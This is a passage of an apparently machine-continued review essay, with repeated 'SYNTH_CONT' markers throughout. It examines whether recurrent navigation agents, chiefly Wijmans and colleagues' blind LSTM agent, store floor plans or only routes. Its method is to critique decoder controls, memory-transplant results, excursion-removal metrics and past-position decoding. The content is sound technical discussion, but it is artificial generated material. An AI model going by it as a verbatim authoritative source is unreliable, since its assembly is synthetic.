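That AUC would look like fairly good evidence of a visit history, even though the decoder has no information about any place. To rule out the clock, the experimenter can train a second decoder on the step number alone and see how much the hidden state improves the prediction. The experimenter can also compare revisits only with first visits at the same stage of an episode. In the example, the clock's AUC then drops to 0.5, while a decoder reading a real visit history would still score above that.

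Beating an untrained network does not settle the matter, since training may have given the agent a better clock.

### When two scores disagree about a map

Researchers commonly score predicted floor plans with intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells that are free in both the true and the predicted plan divided by the number that are free in at least one. Balanced accuracy instead averages the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells.

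A decoder that ignores the hidden state can score higher on IoU than one that has learned something about the layout, even when its balanced accuracy is lower. In a plan of 100 cells, 40 of them free, a decoder that marks every cell as free has an IoU of 40/100 = 40%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on free cells and 0% on blocked ones. A second decoder finds 20 of the free cells and wrongly marks 12 blocked cells as free. Its IoU is only 20/(40 + 12) = 38.5%, but its balanced accuracy is (50% + 80%)/2 = 65%.

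Wijmans and colleagues got conflicting results from two metrics when they tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera. An untrained network scored higher than the trained one on IoU (42.9% to 40.1%) but lower on balanced accuracy (53.1% to 61.8%). They concluded that the experiment gave no convincing evidence either way. The untrained network's scores would fit a decoder that labels nearly every cell free, but averages alone cannot confirm this. It would help if papers also reported the IoU of an all-free plan, which equals the share of cells that are free.

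### Decodable information and used information

Even a decoder that passes every control shows only that the information is available. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes this point about language networks and adds that a decoder may rely on something that correlates with its target. For instance, a decoder for grammatical categories may rely mainly on which words it is given. Similarly, a decoder for "wall ahead" might detect that the agent is about to turn.

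*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that a decoder can read information that doesn't affect a network's output, and can do poorly on activations that do affect it. The study trained an image network to count simple shapes, then compared linear decoders with activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes to match. In the final layers, the decoders could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image that contained an object, yet copying those activations had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the decoders did much worse on the same parts, but copying could change the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covered one network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that these mismatches exist but not how common they are. An LSTM could also hold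 decodable information that it doesn't use, since an old value can remain in $c_t$ simply because no later step overwrote it.

The result for the language-model agent is less clear. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the optimal moves on the maze they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of all its moves were optimal on the decoded maze, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real maze. They infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. However, about 87% of all moves were optimal on the real maze, so the real maze explained the model's moves better than the decoded one. The decoded maze evidently leaves out something the model uses, perhaps because it fixes the agent and the goal to single cells while the model's estimate is spread over several.

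They also tried patching, which copies activations from a run on one maze into a run on another. The mazes in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and in the best action. Copying activations at a single layer changed the model's action in none of 456 runs. Copying them at all layers at once could change it, but doing so at the part of the prompt that describes the maze is almost the same as giving the model the other maze. This result therefore does not show that the model acts on the map the decoders found.

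Several kinds of intervention can test whether a recurrent agent uses the information a decoder finds in its hidden state. In an ablation, the experimenter disables the units that matter most to the decoder, for example by fixing each at its average value, and compares the damage with that from disabling the same number of random units. There may be little damage only because other units carry the same information, or severe damage because the disabled units also did something else. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a variant called amnesic probing, which removes the information associated with a property and measures the effect on behaviour.

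Perturbing the hidden state tests a more specific prediction. The experimenter shifts the state until the decoder's output changes from "clear ahead" to "wall ahead", while the floor in front of the agent stays clear. If the agent uses this information, it should turn away more often than after a random shift of the same size. A null result is again ambiguous, because the policy may use the information but not respond to the particular shift that changes the decoder's output.

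In a memory transplant, the experimenter starts a second agent with the final hidden state of a first agent. If the second agent navigates better than one that starts with an empty memory, the hidden state contains information that can guide a whole journey. This is a more demanding test than predicting a label. But Wijmans and colleagues trained their second agent to use the memory it received, so it may have learned to use information that the first agent stored but never used.

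## Can a blind agent's memory help a second agent find a shorter way?

Wijmans and colleagues modelled their memory transplant on Menzel's experiment with chimpanzees. A second agent receives the first agent's final hidden state and has to repeat or reverse the first agent's trip through an unfamiliar house. If the memory shortens the second agent's path, it must contain useful information about the house. Knowing how the first agent gets around helps us judge whether that information is a map, because an agent that feels its way along walls collects different information from one that can see across a room.

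### Training without a camera

The group calls the first agent blind because it has no camera, depth sensor or sense of touch. At each step it receives the target's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and its distance to the target, capped at 0.5 m. The group added the capped distance because the agent did not learn to stop reliably without it. The simulator adds no noise to the agent's readings or movements.

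The agent therefore has no landmarks to walk towards, but it always has its exact position and the direction of its target. Its only other information about the building is what it can infer from its own movements.

The network turns each of the five inputs into 32 numbers and passes the resulting 160 numbers to an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. The group trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, 411 from the Gibson collection and 72 from Matterport3D. The reward resembles that in *DD-PPO*, with a bonus for stopping within 0.2 m of the target, but the penalty for each step is only 0.001, a tenth of the earlier one. The agent therefore loses little reward when it bumps into things, which is its only way to find a wall.

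The test consisted of 1,008 episodes, 56 in each of 18 Matterport3D buildings that the agent had never entered. The agent had up to 2,000 steps to reach its target. The shortest path from start to target ranged from 1.2 to 30 m and was always at least 10% longer than the straight line between them, so the agent could not reach the target by walking straight towards it.

The blind agent succeeded in 95.1% of the episodes, with an SPL of 62.9 (as a percentage, like all the SPLs below). For comparison, the group cites a 2021 study, co-written by Wijmans, in which an agent with a depth camera had 94.0% success and an SPL of 83.0. That agent had also trained on a larger collection of buildings, so the two differ in more than their sensors, but the figures suggest that a blind agent can reach its target about as often as a sighted one, though by longer routes.

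### Bug algorithms and wall-following

An SPL of 62.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple rule could achieve with the same sensor. For comparison, the group chose the Bug algorithm, which Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov published in 1987. An agent using it heads for the target and follows any wall in the way. It needs to know its position and detect walls, but it doesn't need a record of the layout.

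It is hard for the robot to choose which way to turn at the wall. Suppose the target is 6 m ahead, and a thin wall blocks the way at 3 m. The wall ends 2 m to the robot's left and 8 m to its right. The shortest path, straight to the left end and from there to the target, is 7.2 m. A robot that turns left on hitting the wall travels 3 + 2 + 3.6 = 8.6 m and scores 84. A robot that turns right travels 3 + 8 + 8.5 = 19.5 m and scores 37.

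Wijmans and colleagues built a "clairvoyant" Bug that uses the simulator to choose the better direction, left or right, at each wall. It always reached the target, but its SPL was only 46. The blind agent scored 17 points higher without this help.

This shows that the agent uses a better strategy than the Bug rule, but not that it needs a map, because the clairvoyant Bug is an upper limit only for that rule. A Bug robot traces every alcove and cupboard it meets on its chosen side. The trained agent may have learned when to leave a wall early, or how long the walls of a house usually are, and its weights could store all of this.

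The agent behaves rather like a Bug algorithm. It spends most of a typical episode near a wall, which surprised the researchers because the reward favours speed and a straighter path would be faster. They suggest that it does this because it can find obstacles only by bumping into them and doesn't know the building. Following a wall is a sensible way to find the door in an unknown house. An agent they trained in a single building, with fixed coordinates, learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls.

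To follow a wall, the agent has to notice when it hits one, but it has no collision sensor. It can infer a collision from two position readings if it tried to move forward 25 cm and its position hardly changed. The group trained a linear decoder on a million hidden states to predict whether the last action had caused a collision, and the decoder was right 98% of the time in new buildings. They then added a penalty that pushed most of the decoder's weights towards zero, and selected the units with the largest remaining weights. A decoder using only the top 10 of the 3,072 units was still right 96% of the time.

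The group compares the decoder's 98% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing. The share of steps without a collision would be a fairer baseline. If a fifth of all steps ended in a collision, for example, a decoder that always predicted "no collision" would be right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 98% still leaves few errors of either kind unless collisions are very rare, which is unlikely for an agent that finds its way by touch.

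When the group plotted the activity of the ten units in two dimensions, the points formed four clusters: collisions, successful forward moves, left turns and right turns. The turn clusters are not surprising, because the agent receives its last action as an input. The collision cluster is more interesting because no single observation contains information about whether the agent has collided, so the network must have learned to compare readings across steps. Other units may also carry this information, and the activity of these ten does not by itself show that the agent uses them to follow walls.

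These findings favour a simple rule over a map. The agent has learned to detect walls and follow them, which it could do with very little memory of the layout.

### How far back does the memory need to reach?

If the agent just followed walls, it might need only a short memory. The group tested this by limiting how much of the past could affect the hidden state. With a limit of 100 steps, for example, the program clears the hidden state at step 500 and feeds in observations 401 to 500, and the agent chooses an action from the resulting state. At the next step, the program starts again from an empty state with observations 402 to 501.

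With a budget of one step, the agent almost never reached its target. Its performance rose with the budget and levelled off only at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. In 1,000 steps the agent travels 89.1 m on average, the distance of about 356 unobstructed forward moves. It spends the rest of its steps turning or pushing against obstacles.

The failure with one step of memory is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that has only its current position cannot tell that it has hit a wall and so cannot follow one. A pure Bug robot would fail in the same way. The gains with longer memory are harder to explain by a simple rule. However, a wall-follower also has to remember that it is going around an obstacle and which side the wall is on, and a large obstacle can take hundreds of steps to get around.

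The figure of 1,000 steps is also imprecise. In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues point out that the test puts the agent outside its training conditions. The shortened memory corresponds to an episode that began partway along the path, and an agent starting there might have chosen different actions from the ones in its memory. During training, the position reading is always (0, 0) when the memory is empty, because the coordinate system begins at the agent's starting point. In the test, the reading might be (7, 3) when the memory is empty. This unfamiliar combination, rather than the missing information, may cause some of the drop in performance.

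The group therefore also trained new agents with a fixed budget. These did better than the original agent with the same budget, so the unfamiliar conditions had lowered the original agent's scores. But even the agent with the largest budget they could train, 256 steps, did not match the one with unlimited memory. Larger budgets were out of reach because training with a budget of 128 steps already takes 128 times as much computation. Scores also didn't rise steadily with the budget. The group suspects this is a side effect of the training method, which processes more data at once when the budget is larger. The same effect could have held back the 256-step agent.

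In Georgia Tech's news article *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023), Wijmans says that the agents tend to remember at least their last thousand interactions with the environment. The experiments support a weaker claim, that information from several hundred steps ago probably helps the agent. They don't show what that information is. It could be a floor plan, a list of places already tried, or which side the agent should keep the wall on.

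### Handing the memory to a second agent

In the transplant, the first agent travels from a start S to a target T. The group then places a second agent, with the same sensors and the same network design, at S and sets

$$(h_0, c_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_T, c_T)^{\text{first}},$$

where the subscript $T$ on the right stands for the first agent's last step. The second agent has to reach T, or, in the other version of the experiment, it starts at T and has to return to S. Both agents use the same coordinate system, so a position stored by the first agent has the same meaning for the second.

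The second agent has its own weights. The group trained it by the same procedure as the first, on many trips that each began with a memory left by the first agent. It learned to use these memories because doing so brought it more reward. The first agent received no reward for the second agent's success, so it was not trained to store information for a successor. The test buildings were new to both agents, so the second agent could learn about a building only from the transplanted memory or its own trip.

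With the transplanted memory, the second agent reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. It took more direct paths and rarely followed walls. Wijmans told Georgia Tech he was so surprised by the results that he first suspected a mistake in the experimental design.

The 22 points overstate what the memory contributes, because the second agent also did better than the first in both of the group's controls. In one, it began with a memory of all zeros. In the other, it began with the hidden state of an untrained network that the group had moved along the first agent's path. The two controls performed about equally well. The second agent given the first agent's memory beat both by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success, which puts the controls at an SPL of about 72.

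| Navigator | Episodes counted | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | All 1,008 | 62.9 |
| First agent | Those it completed | About 66 |
| Second agent, empty or random-weights memory | Those the first agent completed | About 72 |
| Second agent, first agent's memory | Those the first agent completed | 85.0 |

About 3 points of the first agent's 22-point deficit come from the choice of episodes. If the first agent never reaches T, it leaves no final memory to transplant, so the group dropped the roughly 50 episodes in which it failed. Those episodes count as zeros in the first agent's score of 62.9. Dividing 62.9 by the success rate of 0.951 gives about 66 for the episodes it completed. The group notes that dropping the failures doesn't bias the comparison with the controls, because all the second agents face the same reduced set.

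This leaves a gap of about 6 points between the first agent and a second agent with an empty memory, which Wijmans and colleagues do not explain. The two agents do not have quite the same information at the start of an episode, although the paper describes it as identical. The first agent starts facing in a random direction, while the second starts with the heading that the first had when it arrived at T. An agent that has just followed a wall usually faces along it, and in most houses the other walls are parallel or perpendicular to that one, so the second agent might be able to tell from this heading how the building's walls run. The training episodes also differed, since the second agent practised only on trips that the first had completed. Either difference might account for a few points, but nobody has tested them separately.

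The fair estimate of the memory's contribution is therefore 13 points, which is still a large effect. The group trained five pairs of agents, and the 95% confidence interval for the score of 85.0 is ±1.6 points. The second agent clearly gets useful information about the building from the first agent's hidden state.

The group also compares the second agent's 85.0 with the best sighted agents' score of about 84, and concludes that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. But the sighted agents were on their first visit, while the second agent had the memory of a completed trip between the same two points. A sighted agent with that memory would be the natural comparison, though it would have little room to improve.

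Neither control distinguishes a map from a record of the path. An untrained LSTM loses old values so quickly that its hidden state is nearly empty by the end of a trip, so it predictably performs like an empty memory. A more informative control would give the second agent the first agent's complete track as a list of coordinates. If the track alone raised the SPL to 85, we would not need to suppose that the hidden state contains anything more.

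The second agent did as well from T to S as from S to T, within the margin of error. This rules out an agent that only replays a stored sequence of actions, such as "forward, forward, turn left", because that sequence would fail on the way back. It does not rule out a stored list of coordinates, because an agent with GPS+Compass could read the list from either end and steer towards each point in turn.

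### Shortcuts, or a tidier version of the same route?

The second agent could save distance by leaving out the first agent's detours or by crossing ground that the first agent never touched. Only crossing new ground would require the second agent to infer something about places outside the first agent's path.

The blind agent's paths had many detours that a shorter route could leave out. The group checked 216 randomly chosen episodes by hand for excursions, parts of the path that roughly form a loop, and found at least one in 62% of the episodes. An average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m.

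To measure both kinds of saving, they used the average distance from one path to the other. For a path $P$ made up of recorded positions, and another path $Q$, this is

$$D(P, Q) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} g(p, q),$$

where $|P|$ is the number of positions in $P$ and $g(p, q)$ is the walking distance between two points. For each position on $P$, the formula finds the nearest position on $Q$, then averages these distances. The result depends on the order of the paths. If $P$ contains a long side trip that $Q$ leaves out, $D(P, Q)$ is large, but $D(Q, P)$ can be zero.

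The group calls the difference between the two directions excursion removal:

$$D(\text{first}, \text{second}) - D(\text{second}, \text{first}).$$

Suppose the first agent walks 4 m along a corridor, turns into a dead end 3 m deep, comes back out, and walks another 4 m to its target. The second agent walks straight down the corridor. Every position on its path lies on the first agent's path, so $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ is zero. The first agent walks 14 m in total, and the 6 m in the dead end are on average 1.5 m from the second agent's path, so $D(\text{first}, \text{second})$ is 6 × 1.5 / 14 = 0.64 m. Excursion removal is therefore 0.64 m.

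With the transplanted memory, excursion removal was 0.52 on the repeated trip, compared with 0.21 for the empty memory and 0.23 for the random-weights memory. On the return trip, the values were 0.51, 0.21 and 0.25. The second agent evidently gains much of its efficiency by skipping detours, but the corridor example shows that it can do this without a map. It could simply store the track as coordinates and, whenever the track returns to an earlier point, delete everything in between. Or it might have nothing to delete, because decoding experiments suggest that the first agent's memory preserves its excursions poorly.

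The only evidence that the second agent crosses new ground is $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$, its average distance from the nearest point on the first agent's path. The group calculated this for episodes in which the first agent's SPL was below its average of 62.9, since an already efficient first path leaves little to improve. The distance was 0.32 m on the repeated trip and 0.55 m on the return trip, with narrow confidence intervals. The group concludes that the memory contains inferences about unexplored space, such as whether an agent can cut diagonally across a room when the first agent walked along two of its sides. Wijmans's doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation* (2022), had already described the result as efficient travel through previously unexplored parts of the environment.

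These distances are small. One forward step is 0.25 m, so the second agent was just over one step away from the old path on the repeated trip and just over two steps away on the return. The group reasoned that the average would be zero if the second agent took the same path. But two agents that move in fixed steps and turn in 10-degree increments will rarely land on exactly the same points, even if they take practically the same route.

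The first agent's habit of following walls could produce an average of this size by itself. The simulated robot is 0.2 m wide, so when it brushes along a wall, its centre is 0.1 m from the surface. In a corridor 1 m wide, a second agent that walks down the middle stays 0.4 m from the first agent's path, so it covers new ground at every step without taking a shortcut.

The same average could also come from real shortcuts. In an empty 4 by 4 m room, a diagonal path is on average 1 m from a path along two of the sides. If the second agent spent a third of its trip on diagonals like this and the rest exactly on the old track, the average would be 0.33 m. The group's example path cuts through unvisited space, so such shortcuts do occur, but the averages don't show how often. The distribution of distances would help, particularly the share of positions more than a metre from the old path.

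The group reports how far the second agent strayed from the first agent's path only for the transplanted memory. The same figure for the empty and random-weights memories would also help, because an agent with no memory of the house explores for itself and will often cross ground that the first agent missed. Distance from the old path therefore doesn't by itself show that the second agent knows the house.

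The results would fit a memory of the first agent's route, with the loops removed, plus some information about the clear space beside it. For example, if the first agent bumped into a wall on its left and then moved freely along it, there is probably clear floor to the right of its path. The second agent can fill in the rest from its training in hundreds of houses, where the middle of a room is usually clear. It could head directly for a later point on the route and return to the old path if it bumped into a table. A memory of only the route's coordinates would explain less, because an agent that merely retraced them would also follow the walls, and the second agent rarely does.

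If the memory contains a strip of clear ground in a consistent coordinate system, it is a metric map of that strip. A map of the house would extend further beyond the route and could serve other trips. The transplant cannot show which of these the memory holds, because both versions of the task use the same two endpoints. A second agent with a map of the house should also benefit when its goal is a third place, such as a room the first agent passed without entering, whereas an agent with only a tidied route would have to leave the route at some point and search.

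### Navigating with the sensors switched off

In all of these trips, the second agent still had GPS+Compass, so it knew its exact position and could combine it with even a few stored coordinates. The group therefore ran a harder version in which the second agent had only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It had to track its position by path integration and could no longer detect collisions, because that requires position readings.

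This was difficult to learn, so the group had to change the reward. They scaled the reward for progress by the length of the trip, so that a long trip earned no more than a short one. They also rewarded the agent for turning towards the shortest path. Without this reward, it had trouble learning the return trip, which it almost always starts facing the wrong way.

The second agent often completed trips of up to about 5 m. It did better on the return trip than on the repeated trip. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to its initial heading, because on the return trip it can make progress by turning round and walking forward. On the repeated trip, the heading left over from the first agent's arrival doesn't show which way to go, so the second agent must get the direction from memory.

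This is good evidence that the hidden state contains distances and directions, at least for short trips. A purely topological graph would not be enough, because the agent cannot recognise the places in it. But a path-integration vector, perhaps with a remembered turn or two, could guide an agent over 5 m without a floor plan. The poorer results on longer trips are just as hard to interpret, because even an agent with a perfect map would get lost if an unnoticed collision threw off its estimate of its own position.

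## Does the blind agent's memory record the building or only the route?

A floor plan in the blind agent's memory could explain the second agent's shorter trips, but so could a record of the route with the detours removed. Wijmans and colleagues therefore looked for a floor plan directly, by training a decoder to predict one from the hidden state.

The decoder takes the agent's hidden state at the end of an episode, a list of 3,072 numbers, and produces a top-down grid of 96 by 96 cells, each labelled free or blocked. Two ordinary network layers first turn the numbers into a stack of coarse grids of 6 by 6 cells, and convolutional layers then double the resolution four times. The group trained the decoder on hidden states from 30 evenly spaced steps of each training episode. They tested it on the final hidden states of 5,000 episodes in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

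Only cells within 2.5 m of the agent's path counted, so the decoder was not judged on rooms the agent never came near. But 2.5 m is much further than a blind agent can detect by bumping into things, so many of the cells that counted were places it had never touched.

The decoded plans had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from the hidden states of an untrained network moved along the same paths. The paper calls the decoded maps surprisingly detailed, which seems generous. If a decoder marks the right amount of free space, an IoU of 32.5% means that about 49% of the cells it marks as free are correct, and an IoU of 12.5% means that about 22% are.

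Neither score means much alone, because the paper doesn't report what share of cells are free. A plan that marked every cell as free would have an IoU equal to that share, so if the share is above a third, that plan would beat the trained agent's decoder. The 20-point gap between the two networks is better evidence. Training clearly gave the agent a memory from which a decoder can draw a better plan.

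In the group's examples, the decoder often gets unvisited places right. When the agent has walked close to one wall, the decoder tends to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the agent may never have touched the second wall.

### A path and some knowledge of houses

Two houses could both have a wall on the agent's left, but one has a second wall 1.5 m to the right, while in the other the floor continues for 5 m. If the agent walks the same way through both and touches nothing on its right, it receives identical readings and has identical hidden states. The decoder must then draw the same plan for both houses, so if it draws a corridor, it is wrong about one of them. When the decoder gets an untouched wall right, it is because houses are alike and corridors are common.

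Wijmans and colleagues accept part of this. They write that predicting unvisited places requires structural regularities as well as the agent's memory. That leaves open whether the agent or the decoder supplies the regularities. The agent may have inferred during its trip that it was probably in a corridor, and stored that. Or it may have stored only its path, and the decoder, which was trained on the true floor plans of many houses, added the second wall.

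Memory of the path alone could explain much of the gap between the trained and untrained networks. The untrained network's final state contains almost no trace of the path, whereas a decoder that can recover the path can at least mark the floor near it. For example, an agent walks 10 m along the left wall of a hall 2 m wide, with 20 m² of free floor. A decoder that marks a half-metre strip beside the path gets 5 m² right and scores 25%. If it has also learned that halls are usually at least 1.5 m wide, it marks 15 m² and scores 75%. To do this, it needs the path and the side the wall is on, and the agent's collisions reveal the side.

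Research on phone tracking shows that a person's path can reveal much of a room's layout. In *Walk2Map*, Mura, Pajarola and colleagues (2021) trained networks to draw a room using only the path of a person walking through it. They simulated walks through scanned rooms from Matterport3D, one of the two collections used to train the blind agent, and added about 50,000 simpler rooms from another source. The networks recovered the outline of new rooms with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97 on simulated walks and 0.96 on 20 real ones. They also located furniture, with scores of 0.78 and 0.70 respectively, although a path directly shows only where furniture is absent.

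That was an easier task than drawing a house from a blind agent's trip. Each plan covered a single room with walls at right angles, and a cell counted as correct if the network was off by no more than 25 cm. The simulated walkers also crossed most of the room, circled the furniture and visited every door, so their paths nearly traced the plan. An agent on its way to a target passes through several rooms without covering any of them. The F1 scores are therefore not comparable with the agent's IoU, but they show that a network can turn a path into a plausible plan even when no navigator has stored one.

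A floor's layout can sometimes be recovered from walking paths without knowledge of typical buildings. In *Walks2Maps*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 22 walks along 11 routes on an office floor from phone motion data and Wi-Fi distance measurements. When they shaded the area within 0.6 m of the recovered paths, the layout of the corridors and aisles appeared. However, they had many walks on one floor, while the agent's hidden state covers a single trip.

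The obvious control is to give a decoder the agent's true path instead of its hidden state and have it draw the same test houses. If this decoder also scored about 32.5%, the decoded plans would not be evidence that the memory contains more than the path. No study appears to have run this control on a recurrent navigation agent.

Testing this would need some care, because a blind agent's readings consist of little more than its path. A good enough decoder given the full log of those readings would do at least as well as any decoder of the hidden state, whether or not the agent had built a map. It would be more useful to compare the hidden state with a list of positions alone, because positions don't distinguish a collision from a turn on the spot. If the hidden state yielded better floor plans than the positions did, the agent must have remembered something about the walls as well as its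 path.

I think the most informative test would compare the floor plan decoded from the agent's hidden state with one drawn from the path as the agent remembers it. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second decoder, of the same design as the first, to mark every place the agent had visited. Another network could draw a floor plan from those marks. If the plan decoded directly from the hidden state were clearly more accurate, the memory would contain information about the building that the recovered path lacks.

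### Where was the agent a hundred steps ago?

The path explanation only works if the memory contains a reasonably good path. To check this, Wijmans and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from the current hidden state, where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. Each network predicts the displacement from the agent's present position, and the group divided its error by the true displacement:

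$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the present position, $s_{t-k}$ is the position $k$ steps ago, and $\hat{s}_{t-k}$ is the network's prediction of $s_{t-k}$. A network that always predicts the present position has a relative error of 1.

For positions 100 steps back, the average error is 1.0 m (a relative error of 0.55) with the right hidden state and 3.2 m (a relative error of 1.0) with one from another trip. An error of 1 m is small for an agent that walks about 9 m in 100 steps, so the hidden state seems to contain a rough record of the recent path.

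The comparison with other trips may make that record look better than it is. A hidden state from the wrong trip lacks the agent's present position and heading as well as its past. The sensor supplies the present position and heading at every step, and they help in guessing where the agent came from. At step 110, for instance, the position 100 steps earlier must lie within 2.5 m of the start, because the agent can have made at most ten forward moves by step 10. Later in the trip, a point partway back towards the start is often a reasonable guess.

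A decoder given only the current readings and the step number would show how well past positions can be guessed without the agent's memory. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) made a similar comparison, decoding a goal's location from an agent's memory and from the current camera image alone. Wijmans and colleagues do not report such a comparison for past positions.

The same omission affects a recent study of a simulated drone. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained an LSTM agent to cross a 20 m square while avoiding ten moving aircraft. It has no building to map, but it does have to remember things, because its readings of the traffic arrive irregularly and its target disappears from view for 40 steps at a time. They fitted linear decoders to the hidden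 states from one set of 250 episodes, tested them on another 250, and scored each by

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2,$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error after rescaling the target quantity to a standard deviation of 1. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A score of 0.84 means a typical error of 0.4 standard deviations.

Scores for the drone's present position were 0.80 to 0.86. Scores for its position and its distance from the nearest aircraft were 0.72 to 0.84 for ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. Conrad and colleagues interpret the decline as a gradually fading memory.

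However, the drone moves only 15 cm per step, and its readings include its distances from the edges of the square, which reveal its current position. If its positions are spread evenly over the square, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 5.8 m. A straight flight of 1.5 m changes each coordinate by about 1.1 m on average, so a decoder that always output the current position would score $1 - (1.06/5.77)^2 \approx 0.97$.

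| Steps back | Distance flown | Reported scores | Score for guessing the present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 m | 0.72–0.84 | About 0.97 |
| 30 | 4.5 m | 0.55–0.64 | About 0.70 |

The last column is only a rough estimate. If the drone spends most of its time near the middle of the square, the guess would do worse, especially at 30 steps. But the reported scores are no higher than an agent with no memory of its path might produce, so they add little evidence that recurrent agents record where they have been. The blind agent's 100-step result is stronger evidence because the agent goes much further in that time and often changes direction.

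### Forgotten detours

The blind agent may forget its detours and keep only what matters for reaching the goal. Wijmans and colleagues drew this conclusion from 216 episodes in which they had marked excursions by hand. Their decoders did worse on positions that belonged to an excursion than on the rest of the path.

Some of this apparent forgetting could come from the group's use of relative error, which divides the decoder's error by the distance to the remembered place. An excursion ends near where it began, so an agent that has just left a dead end is still close to the places it visited inside. If the decoder misplaces a spot 2 m away by 1 m, the relative error is 0.5. The same mistake about a spot 8 m back along a straight corridor gives a relative error of only 0.125. This difference makes excursions look worse remembered than they are.

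Detours are also harder for a decoder to guess. For the ordinary parts of the path, the group used only pairs of positions with no excursion between them, so a decoder could do fairly well by assuming that the agent had walked more or less directly from one to the other. The same problem appeared when the group tried to predict the agent's future positions, and there forgetting cannot be the cause. Predictions ten steps ahead were better than chance, but over longer periods the decoders made large errors whenever the agent was about to backtrack. An agent on its first visit doesn't know that it is about to enter a dead end, so its hidden state cannot contain the detour.

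One piece of evidence doesn't depend on relative error. In an example the group shows, the decoder that marks all visited places is less confident along an excursion than along the rest of the path. One example cannot establish how much the agent forgets, but together with the other results it suggests that the effect is real.

If the agent forgets dead ends, that counts against a record of the whole building. A blind agent learns about walls by hitting them, and in a dead end it may hit three, so it should have more information about that part of the building than about most others. A general-purpose map would keep this information because it could help on later trips to other goals, but an agent that will never make another trip has no such use for it.

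Wijmans and colleagues favor the view that the agent's map depends on the task, keeping the parts of the house that matter for reaching the goal. The agent might instead keep a compressed route, a series of points from start to target with the loops removed. Either memory would leave out dead ends, so the fact that the agent forgets them doesn't show which kind it has. But a selective map would include what lies beside the route, such as the corridor's width and the openings along it, while a compressed route would not.

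The agent may also remember a place but not when it visited. The past-position decoders predict where the agent was at a particular time, so they could fail even if the agent remembers that there is an alcove on the left. Wijmans and colleagues could check this with their existing data by scoring the decoded floor plans separately around excursions and around the rest of the path. If the plans are as good around the excursions, the agent has kept the layout and lost only the timing. If they are much worse there, a compressed route is the more likely explanation.

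Another recurrent agent may store a route. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes an agent that moves one square at a time through mazes that can change during an episode, and that updates its hidden state repeatedly before each move. The state settled faster when the agent kept it from the previous move than when the experimenters reset it, even if the maze had changed in between. The paper takes this as evidence that the state represents a path to the goal. But a map of the maze would also change little between moves, so a state that stored a map would settle faster too.

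### A maze with fewer clues

Randomly generated mazes make it harder for a decoder to fill in walls from general knowledge of layouts. In *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to explore mazes of 25 cells, each 2 m square, and visit as many cells as it could in 70 seconds. They compared an LSTM with several other designs, including one that writes to a grid of memory cells aligned with the maze. All received an estimate of the robot's position. Training also penalised errors in predicting the maze's walls, which pushed every design to store the layout.

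The LSTM explored about as well as the rest, with coverage between 65% and 83% for all designs. But only the grid memory learned the layout, reducing the error in its predicted walls from 0.33 to 0.1 over an episode. The LSTM and the other designs either predicted a few walls close to the robot or put walls in open space, and sometimes the robot kept circling the same wall.

This fits the suspicion that the blind agent's decoder relies heavily on the regularity of houses, but the comparison is imperfect. A robot that visits 16 cells has passed through at least 15 of the 40 places where an inner wall could stand, so remembering the route alone would be enough to rule out walls there. The LSTM apparently failed to retain even that. At 50 actions a second, its episodes last about 3,500 steps, compared with a maximum of 2,000 for the blind agent, and it also has to control four legs. Its failure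 is therefore better evidence of how long an LSTM can retain any spatial information than of whether it stores maps or routes. It also shows that an LSTM may not acquire a usable map even when it is explicitly trained to build one.

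## Do sighted agents remember visited places and reachable ones?

Sighted agents have less need than blind ones to remember a building's layout, because they can look again for a wall they have forgotten, while a blind agent may have to bump into it. Their memory is also harder to study, because a decoder that detects a wall from the hidden state may be using only information from the current image.

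Dwivedi and colleagues (2022) studied sighted agents with a method called iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts). They trained decoders for many facts about the agent and its surroundings, including which nearby spots the agent could reach and whether it had visited its current location before.

### Eight networks on the same paths

The agents move through furnished rooms in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors. Each episode takes place in a single room, so the study can't show whether an agent remembers corridors or the connections between rooms.

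Every agent has a GRU with 512 hidden units, which receives the processed image and a description of the target. The image is processed either by ResNet18, a standard network already trained to classify photographs and kept fixed during navigation training, or by a small five-layer network trained together with the GRU. Training each version separately on each task gave four agents.

| Task | Image network | Success | SPL |
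|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectGoal | ResNet18 | 0.458 | 0.23 |
| ObjectGoal | Small network | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| PointGoal | ResNet18 | 0.925 | 0.755 |
| PointGoal | Small network | 0.878 | 0.712 |

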